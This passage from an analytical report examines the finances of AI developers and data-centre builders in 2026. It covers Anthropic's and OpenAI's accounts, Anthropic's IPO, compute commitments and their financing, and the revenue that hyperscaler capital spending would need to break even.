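The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including research. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its compute costs nearly quadrupled. Its compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from two dollars to 55 cents. The half-year loss combines a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter with a profit of $974 million in the second, the company's first operating profit.

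Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. For example, an investor might lend $1 billion with the right to exchange the loan for shares currently worth $1 billion. If the share price triples, the company owes shares worth $3 billion and must record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid out no cash. The debt disappears once the investor takes the shares.

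The charge grew because Anthropic became more valuable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports it as $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. It reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, who end up with a smaller part of the company, but it doesn't affect whether Claude earns more than it costs to develop and run. By the end of September, the charge had reached $94.3 billion for the year, out of a net loss of $104 billion. Another $10.4 billion came mostly from how Anthropic accounts for financing agreements with its partners.

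Anthropic's cash flow was more favourable than either loss. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier.

### The third quarter

Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter although revenue rose 47%. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than capacity it books for several years, and to about $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation programme. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

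Anthropic also publishes an adjusted result that excludes donations and share-based pay. On this basis, its margin was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. Excluding donations is reasonable because Anthropic could stop them without harming its products, but excluding share-based pay is harder to defend because AI developers use it to attract researchers.

The short-term contracts are a sign of strong demand, but they also make growth less profitable. Anthropic acknowledged earning less revenue per dollar of compute than in the second quarter, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

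### Did Anthropic's models pay for themselves?

The accounts allow a rough version of the GPT-5 test. This version treats the first half of 2026 as the period when Anthropic developed its models, and the third quarter as when it began to earn back what it had spent on them.

Anthropic's operating costs in the first half were $17 billion. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least $5.9 billion of its compute spending went on training, research and internal use, which leaves at most $3.1 billion for serving customers. Sales, marketing and partner fees cost another $3.2 billion. Subtracting the costs of serving customers and sales leaves at least $10.7 billion. Counting all of that as development would overstate development costs, because it includes administration and donations.

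Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* reports a gross margin of 85% for the third quarter, citing people familiar with an investor presentation. On revenue of $17 billion, that is a gross profit of $14.4 billion. If sales and partner fees took the same share of revenue as in the first half, about $11.1 billion remained, enough to cover six months of development costs.

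This strongly supports Amodei's claim that models can pay for themselves, at least at his own company in 2026. It also fits his explanation of why the company as a whole made no profit. On the same assumptions, development spending, as defined here, rose from an average of $5.3 billion a quarter in the first half to about $11.7 billion in the third quarter, and that increase used up everything the existing models earned.

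The result needs some caution because part of the third quarter's revenue came from models that Anthropic had developed before 2026, when it was making large losses. The 85% comes from an investor presentation and isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 30%, which includes the cost of serving free users. It is also a different measure from the "compute margin" of just over 40% that some reports mention. The compute margin is the share of revenue left after paying for all compute, including research, and it agrees with the 58% in the table.

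The calculation also covers an unusually good period. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, and when revenue grows that fast, costs from the previous half-year almost always look small by comparison. If revenue had stayed at the second quarter's level of $11.6 billion, the same margins would have left about $7.5 billion every three months, and payback would have taken a little over four months. That is still much quicker than GPT-5's payback.

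### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company priced them at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Several of these companies make or rent out the chips Anthropic uses, so part of their investment will probably return to them as payment for compute.

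Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. That was less than the $2 trillion under discussion in early October. Some investors had lowered their valuations after seeing the detailed figures, partly because quarterly revenue growth had slowed from more than 140% to about 45%.

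Anthropic's offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic would eventually have to make a yearly profit of $60 billion to justify that valuation at 25 times profit, a fairly generous multiple for a mature company. The listing shows that investors expect large profits and will pay for more compute in the meantime, but it is weak evidence that the profits will come.

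### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI does not publish its accounts, but leaked accounts show that its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, while its operating loss rose from $8.8 billion to $20.9 billion. R&D cost more than the company's revenue in 2025. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, gives the other main costs as $7.5 billion for delivering its products and $5.7 billion for sales and marketing.

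OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion is as hard to interpret as Anthropic's. It includes a non-cash charge of $41.6 billion for changes in the value of investors' claims, according to Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses*. Some analysts remove one-time items and get an underlying loss of about $8 billion. That can't be a good measure of the business, because its operating costs exceeded its revenue by $20.9 billion.

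The figures for 2026 are even less reliable, because they are unaudited and come from a November investor presentation that the Wall Street Journal saw. Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, reports that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The table compares the two companies' third quarters, in billions of dollars.

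| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI (unaudited) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | about +2.5 | −10.9 |
| Adjusted margin | 15% | −109% |
| Result including share-based pay | −0.6 (after $2.0 billion of donations) | about −13.5 |

OpenAI's adjusted costs were roughly $21 billion, about 45% more than Anthropic's, while its revenue was 41% lower. Its compute costs alone probably exceeded its revenue, since it planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter.

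Much of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic comes from who uses their products. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The other 91.5% cost money to serve and bring in little. Anthropic mostly sells to businesses that pay for each use. OpenAI has started showing advertisements to earn money from free users, and it says businesses now provide more than half its revenue.

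OpenAI's loss fell from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. The total loss still grew, because costs rose by about $4 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. The loss will shrink only when revenue grows by more dollars than costs do, which has not happened in any quarter in these figures.

### Revenue and the forecast

*AI in 2030* relied on AI revenue continuing to grow about threefold a year, and so far it has grown faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are their recent revenues scaled up to a full year.

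| | Combined run rate | Growth to the next date, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 4.7-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 7.5-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | |

Threefold growth would have brought OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate to $90 billion in January 2027, and they passed that about five months early. They also beat their own plans. Early in 2026, OpenAI reportedly planned to grow about 2.2-fold over the year, and Anthropic fourfold at most. By the end of July, Anthropic's run rate had risen from $9 billion to about $65 billion.

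Run rates can mislead, because a company can calculate one by multiplying an unusually good month by twelve. In October, OpenAI gave its run rate as about $50 billion, some $20 billion below the figure investors had heard a month earlier, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*. The August total still looks sound, because the two companies' reported third-quarter revenue adds up to $27 billion, or $108 billion annualized.

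Growth has slowed since early 2026. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again. Combined revenue grew by a little under 50% from the second quarter to the third. At that rate, it would still grow more than fourfold in a year. Threefold yearly growth requires only 32% a quarter.

You and Bye think the surge may have been a one-time effect of coding agents becoming good enough for everyday work in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue jumped similarly after ChatGPT's launch, then its growth slowed from more than tenfold a year to threefold. Revenue can keep rising for some time after such a jump as more customers adopt the same product. Another jump would depend on what the next models can do.

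### How the two companies count revenue

The combined series adds figures that the companies calculate differently. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, OpenAI counts only the share it receives. Anthropic counts the full price and records the cloud company's fee as a cost. Accountants call this the principal-versus-agent question. A principal sells its own product through a reseller and reports the full price, while an agent reports only the commission it earns. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected regulators and investors to examine Anthropic's choice closely.

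Whether Anthropic subtracts partner fees from revenue or counts them as an expense makes no difference to profit, but it noticeably affects revenue because cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of the company's sales in the first half of 2026. Partner fees rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, when they were close to zero. Subtracting that amount would lower Anthropic's revenue for the half-year by about 17%, to $13.6 billion. The same percentage cut would lower its run rate from $65 billion to $54 billion, still well above OpenAI's roughly $40 billion.

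Reducing Anthropic's run rate by 17% throughout hardly changes the growth. The combined run rate would have risen from about $28 billion to $94 billion, or 3.3-fold instead of 3.5-fold.

### Prices, rivals and open-weight models

Anthropic's high gross margin gives it room to cut prices, and it may have to, because OpenAI has lowered the prices of its newest models to win business customers. In October OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two others in its range.

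At a gross margin of 85%, an answer that sells for $1 costs 15 cents to produce. If the price falls to 50 cents and the cost stays the same, the developer earns 35 cents instead of 85 and needs 2.4 times as many sales to make the same gross profit. At GPT-5's margin of 30%, the answer costs 70 cents, so the developer would lose 20 cents on each one if the price halved. A price war would therefore first hurt a company with many free users. But Anthropic would also be vulnerable, because it is close to break-even after paying for research. Even a 10% price cut with no extra sales would have reduced its third-quarter revenue by $1.7 billion and its profit by nearly as much.

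Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If prices fall equally fast, the gross margin stays the same but the gross profit on each answer shrinks, so usage has to grow to keep total profit from falling.

The cost of a token can also be a poor guide to the cost of an answer, because reasoning models use extra tokens. FutureSearch (2024) published a fairly optimistic analysis of OpenAI's profitability and later explained that it had been wrong because it left these tokens out. It had compared the price of a token with its cost, and both fell roughly as expected. A developer that charges per token passes the cost of the extra tokens on to its customers, but one that charges a fixed monthly subscription has to absorb it unless it limits use.

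Open-weight models limit what developers can charge for older abilities. Once anyone can download a model of similar quality, many companies can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of inference. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the gap is similar for other capabilities, a model that needs ten months to pay for itself, as GPT-5 did, would have cheap substitutes before then. A model that needs only three or four months, as Anthropic's seem to, would pay for itself before the substitutes appeared.

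The lag between closed and open-weight models is only a rough guide to how long a closed model can command a premium. Customers may stay longer because they have built their software around the model, or leave earlier because another closed model is better. Google took the lead from GPT-5 well before any open-weight model could have caught up. Competition among the leading companies may be a greater threat to payback than open-weight models are. If the whole industry released models more slowly, all of these companies would benefit, because each would have longer to earn money from each model.

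Anthropic's customers have so far spent much more each year. In September, those who had already been customers a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The company also depends less on its largest customers. The top five provided 36% of revenue in the first quarter and 21% in the third.

Some of this revenue may not last. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Stricter enforcement would reduce these sales. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* raises the question of how much Anthropic earns from developers who use Claude's output to train competing models. These developers pay once and may then take business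 from Anthropic.

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from customers who pay by usage. They can cut their spending at short notice, but Anthropic has to pay for much of its compute years ahead, whether or not anyone uses it. Amodei said on a podcast in early 2026 that if you buy compute for tenfold yearly growth and get only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt".

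## What revenue the whole data-centre buildout needs

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, so a developer's profits wouldn't show that the companies that buy the chips and build the data centres can earn their money back. For the four largest of those companies to recover what they plan to spend in 2026 alone, customers would have to pay about $200 billion a year for compute over the following five years.

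### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025, according to the Financial Times. In spring 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, and that total has hardly changed since. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks their guidance for 2026, in billions of dollars.

| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
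| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter they spent $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its figure because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. Sources disagree about which year the $170 billion refers to. Fitzgerald lists it under 2026, while 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) gives the financial year ending in June 2027 in one place and calendar 2027 in another.

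None of the four has published a firm total for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". The report in 聯合新聞網 says Alphabet's capex will exceed $300 billion, but the remark it quotes from Alphabet's finance chief gives no figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

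SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

Capex also leaves out much of what the hyperscalers have agreed to pay later. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, and another $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases that had not yet started. Meta is contributing a fifth of the $41 billion cost of two sites in Louisiana and Texas, and will pay for the rest through rent from 2028 and 2029.

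### Where the money comes from

For years the hyperscalers paid for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capex of the four hyperscalers and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

The combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft overtook their operating cash flow when forecast, even without Oracle. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft, for a total of about −$26 billion. Part of Alphabet's deficit came from a European fine and from stocking up on chips to sell. Over the past twelve months, the four companies' combined free cash flow was still positive at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

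Borrowing covers some of the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027.

Alphabet and Meta are also selling shares, which is unusual for companies of their size. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta is aiming for up to $95 billion, its largest share sale ever. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* reports that the first terms are $25 billion of ordinary shares and $12.5 billion of preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones. Nvidia agreed to buy $3 billion of Meta's stock, which helps Meta pay for Nvidia's chips.

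Companies can also lease chips and servers instead of buying them, as SpaceX arranged to do in a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo.

### What the developers have promised to pay

Builders and lenders take these risks partly because AI developers have signed long contracts for the capacity. News reports put Anthropic's commitments at $518 billion to $901 billion, depending on what they count.

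The lowest figure for Anthropic's compute commitments, at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, comes from a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September. According to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic either can't cancel about 80% of that or must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. After the prospectus became public, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added $417 billion of contracts to $125–150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $542–567 billion. Tom's Hardware added up every deal named in the prospectus and got $782–807 billion. MarketWatch also reached $807 billion, but *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) warns against reading that figure as a fixed liability, since it mixes commitments with possible spending.

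The September and October figures can be reconciled almost exactly.

| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Reuters' count in September | 518 |
| Google chips for delivery in 2028–2031 | 125–150 |
| Contracts with the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda | 86 |
| Larger contracts with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google | 53 |
| Tom's Hardware's count in October | 782–807 |

Some of the additions are much less binding than the original contracts. From early 2027, either side can end the SpaceX agreement, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice.

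Anthropic has since reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

The first year's bill is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter pace, which is $68 billion. If Anthropic kept spending 58% of its revenue on compute, it would need to bring in about $122 billion over those twelve months. From then until the end of 2030, the obligations average about $117 billion a year, which at the same share would require annual revenue of roughly $200 billion, three times the present level. If revenue kept growing at its third-quarter rate of 47% a quarter, Anthropic would reach that level in about nine months. If revenue stopped growing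 now, Anthropic couldn't cover these obligations from revenue alone.

Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

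OpenAI's position is weaker because it has less revenue and larger losses. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, more than four times its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was giving investors a lower target, of about $600 billion spent on compute by 2030. Its contract with Oracle, for about $300 billion, is the largest on record.

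### Who loses if a developer can't pay

Anthropic has to pay Google a minimum amount even if demand for Claude is weak and the chips go unused. The SpaceX agreement leaves more of the risk of weak demand with SpaceX, which would have to find another tenant for its chips at short notice.

But if Anthropic ran out of money and couldn't make the payments it has promised, the loss would fall back on the builders and their lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders protect themselves in one large deal. A company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the lenders. If the rent stops, the company can sell the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers part of any loss.

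The lenders fall into three groups. The first two put up $30 billion, have a guarantee from Broadcom and are repaid before the third. Of their money, $24 billion earns 5.75% interest. The third group put up $4.5 billion without a guarantee and earns 8.5%. The 2.75-point difference saves the borrower up to $660 million a year on the $24 billion. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of that saving, because being repaid first also lowers the lenders' risk.

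In a larger deal in October, worth $63 billion, Broadcom agreed to pay the difference if the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when $10 billion was outstanding and the chips sold for $4 billion. Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion, bringing the total recovered to $7.25 billion, and the lenders would lose the remaining $2.75 billion.

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School says such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. The losses would probably arrive together, because Anthropic is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and used chips would then sell for little while Broadcom's own sales fell. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA adds that TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them.

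### Whether finance has become a limit

Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. It cited the nearly $50 billion investors had lent for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $15 billion of this was for five data centres where Google partly guarantees the rent. Much of the lending was in place before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, and the lenders without Broadcom's protection accepted the risk for a return of 8.5%.

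AI shares began falling in the autumn, soon after the Nasdaq's record high on 6 October. Third-quarter results cut the value of the largest technology companies by almost $900 billion. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4%, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that by 25 November the main index of chip makers was more than 43% below its June record, and Anthropic's shares had traded as low as $73.85, 11% below their offer price.

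Share prices reflect politics and the wider economy as well as doubts about returns. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) links the fall in tech shares on 5 November to the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections, which investors thought could slow data-centre construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in building could put around 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk. New tariffs and rising inflation added to the losses later in the month.

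The bond market offers more direct evidence about finance. The yield on bonds due in 2031 from CoreWeave, a "neocloud" whose main business is renting out AI chips, rose to almost 18%. A company that has to pay that much to borrow will struggle to build anything. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX competes with the neoclouds, said debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres.

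Stronger companies could still raise very large sums. The $63 billion Broadcom deal came nearly three weeks into the sell-off. Meta increased the ordinary-share part of its offering from $22.5 billion to $25 billion. Anthropic then raised more than $107 billion in November, including private sales, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

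Epoch AI's conclusion has therefore held so far for the leading developers and hyperscalers, but it no longer holds for the smaller companies that build some of their sites. Shares in Cipher, which is developing one of the five data centres for Anthropic, fell more than 14% on 5 November. Cipher already had its loan for that site, so the damage would affect later projects.

### The break-even calculation

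Suppose the hyperscalers spend C on equipment and buildings that earn money for n years, and investors expect a yearly return of r. The equal yearly payment that returns their money with that profit is:

payment = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Banks use the same formula to calculate mortgage payments. With C at $725 billion, r at 10% and n at five years, the payment is $191 billion a year.

The owner also pays for electricity and maintenance, which cost about 2.4% of the upfront price each year at Epoch AI's typical one-gigawatt site. On $725 billion that is $17 billion a year, bringing the annual total to $208 billion.

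That covers one year's spending. If the companies spend the same amount every year, after five years they will have five years' worth of equipment in service, and customers will have to pay 5 × $208 billion, or about $1 trillion, a year for compute.

Most of these customers are developers, which have other costs and want to make a profit. If half of what end users pay goes on compute, a reasonable assumption for a healthy developer, end users have to spend about $2 trillion a year. At Anthropic's third-quarter share of 58%, the total would be about $1.8 trillion.

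The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column doubles the middle one to get the bill for end users.

| Assumption | Compute revenue for one year's capex | Compute revenue with five years' capex in service | End-user spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: five years, 10% return | $208 billion | $1.04 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Assets last three years | $309 billion | $1.54 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
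| Assets last six years | $184 billion | $0.92 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 5% return | $185 billion | $0.92 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 15% return | $233 billion | $1.17 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 30% of capex isn't for AI | $146 billion | $0.73 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 35% of capex goes on buildings that last 20 years | $171 billion | $0.86 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

The last row is more realistic than the base case. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking and 35% on data centres, which it expects to last seven to 40 years. The non-AI share of spending is harder to estimate. Amazon's capex outside its cloud business, such as on warehouses, was about $28 billion in the third quarter, or 13% of the four companies' total. Their cloud businesses also serve many customers who don't use AI.

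A shorter equipment life matters mainly because it leaves companies with less equipment to earn revenue from. If chips and buildings lasted three years instead of five and companies kept spending $725 billion a year, they would have 40% less equipment in service. They would need about $930 billion of compute revenue a year, which is slightly less than in the base case, but revenue per chip would have to be almost 50% higher.

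The errors can also add up. If buildings last 20 years, the requirement falls to about $0.5 trillion of compute revenue with six-year servers, an 8% return and 30% of the capex going to purposes other than AI. For the same fleet and building life, the requirement is $1.3 trillion with three-year servers, a 15% return and all the capex going to AI.

Assuming constant spending of $725 billion a year is cautious. If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, their capex for 2025 to 2027 will total about $2.1 trillion. In the base case, that would require $614 billion a year of compute revenue, excluding anything they buy from 2028 onward. The requirement also rises when other companies are included. At Epoch AI's estimate of nearly $1 trillion a year for AI capex worldwide, five years of spending would require about $1.4 trillion a year of compute revenue and $2.9 trillion a year from end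 users.

### How long chips keep their value

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. This yearly charge, called depreciation, lowers their reported profit. Alphabet generally uses six years. If it spent $130 billion on servers in a year, it would charge $22 billion a year over six years or $43 billion a year over three. The difference is most of a quarter's profit, since Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the third quarter, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

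In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the hyperscalers of depreciating their servers over too many years. He argued that new chips make old ones obsolete within two to three years, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years because the chips stay useful that long, and that chips it sold in 2020 were still heavily used. The hyperscalers' own estimates differ too. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its servers' assumed life to five and a half.

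Changing the accounts doesn't change how much cash a chip brings in, so the break-even calculation depends on how long a chip can earn more than it costs to run. Matsuoka assumes a four-year life for accounting but expects older chips to stay in use afterwards. He measures the cost of inference per petabyte of data read from memory, because reading memory is usually the bottleneck. A new GB300 costs about 17 cents per petabyte in 2026, including its purchase price, while an H100 that is already paid off costs about 5 cents.

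On these figures, old chips are clearly worth running, and their owners can undercut anyone who buys new ones. The owner of a paid-off H100 can make a profit charging 10 cents, a price at which the buyer of a GB300 loses money. But older chips don't have enough memory to serve very large models.

An owner with a limited power supply may earn more by replacing chips that still work, because Nvidia's Rubin chips move about 2.2 times as much data per watt as an H100. Matsuoka calculates that replacement is worthwhile once customers pay more than about 11 cents per petabyte, if memory prices have returned to normal. Owners would therefore keep old chips longest when customers pay low prices and the chips earn least, so a long working life doesn't guarantee a good return.

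Rents in 2026 supported Nvidia's position. According to Matsuoka, Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, with over 200,000 chips, for about $1.25 billion a month. That is roughly $8 per chip-hour, far above the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed for H100s, even though many of the chips at the site date from 2024. But these rents reflect the shortage of compute in 2026, while Burry's argument is about what happens when supply catches up.

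### Earlier estimates of the gap

Investors have published calculations like this since 2023. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote the best-known one, *AI's $600B Question*, in June 2024. He started with Nvidia's expected sales of $150 billion a year, doubled them to include buildings and energy, and doubled them again so that the companies using the chips could make a 50% gross margin. The result, which did not include interest, was $600 billion. This is better understood as the revenue one year's chips have to earn over their whole life, though readers often took it as the revenue AI needed every year.

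In September 2025, the consultancy Bain forecast data-centre capex of about $500 billion a year by 2030. It calculated that companies would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue to support that spending at a sustainable ratio of investment to sales. Even after counting the savings AI might bring to businesses, Bain found that revenue would still fall $800 billion short.

JPMorgan's analysts estimated in November 2025 that AI investment through 2030 would have to generate $650 billion of revenue a year in perpetuity to earn a 10% return. They expected roughly $5 trillion of spending on data centres and AI infrastructure.

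The next table applies each method to five years of capex at $725 billion a year, scaling the original result in proportion.

| Method | Yearly revenue needed | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $0.5 trillion | Revenue continues forever |
| Sequoia | $1.5 trillion | No return for investors |
| Base case above | $2.1 trillion | Five-year life, 10% return |
| Bain | $2.9 trillion | Revenue is four times capex |

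JPMorgan's figure looks too low for equipment that wears out. Recovering the $5 trillion over five years with a 10% return would take $1.3 trillion a year, before running costs. The revenue implied by Bain's ratio looks too high, because Bain assumes that AI companies can invest only as small a share of their revenue as businesses that depend less on equipment.

A common reply to all four is that some of the return never appears as AI revenue. Meta uses chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show, and Google uses them to answer searches. Google's advertising revenue grew 10.6% in the third quarter, and its chief executive said AI was increasing the number of searches. Such gains could justify part of the spending, but they are hard to measure. Google's management admitted that AI answers don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links.

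### How far revenue has to grow

Generative AI brought in roughly $175 billion a year in mid-2026. This is a rough estimate because many companies don't report AI revenue separately, and some money may be counted twice when a software company passes part of its sales on to an AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about $105 billion of the total. Epoch AI puts the combined revenue of the six leading Chinese companies at about a tenth of that, which leaves about $60 billion for everyone else.

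End users would therefore have to spend about 12 times as much to reach $2.1 trillion. AI revenue would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year to get there by the end of 2030, when the fifth year of spending ends. If it tripled each year, as *AI in 2030* assumes, it would get there in the autumn of 2028.

The four companies' capital spending has been falling relative to the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2024 the four spent about $250 billion, or 38 times the two labs' combined annualised revenue at the end of that year. The ratio fell to 14 in 2025. The capital spending planned for 2026 is seven times the labs' annualised revenue as of August.

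Sales of compute show a similar pattern. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion and Amazon's cloud business grew 39% to $46 billion. Their combined annualised revenue was about $157 billion higher than a year earlier, compared with the $118 billion a year needed in the base case to support the $410 billion of capex from 2025.

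Not all of that growth came from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending about $16 billion a quarter more on compute than a year earlier. If all of that increase had gone to these three clouds, it would account for two-fifths of their growth. Some of the customers are also paying with investors' money. OpenAI covers part of its bill by raising capital, so that part of its spending will continue only while investors fund it.

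Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the company's cloud revenue to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of such growth from the present pace would take it to about $360 billion a year, roughly a third of the $1 trillion that five years of capex would need. Some of that revenue would have to pay for older equipment and for services unrelated to AI.

Matsuoka estimates the required growth in tokens instead of dollars. He expects installed capacity to grow about 2.6-fold by 2029, and the data each token needs from memory to fall by 30% a year. New capacity then pays for itself only if token use grows about 1.9-fold a year for four years. If efficiency improves by only 15% a year, 1.6-fold annual growth is enough, because each token uses more of the hardware's capacity.

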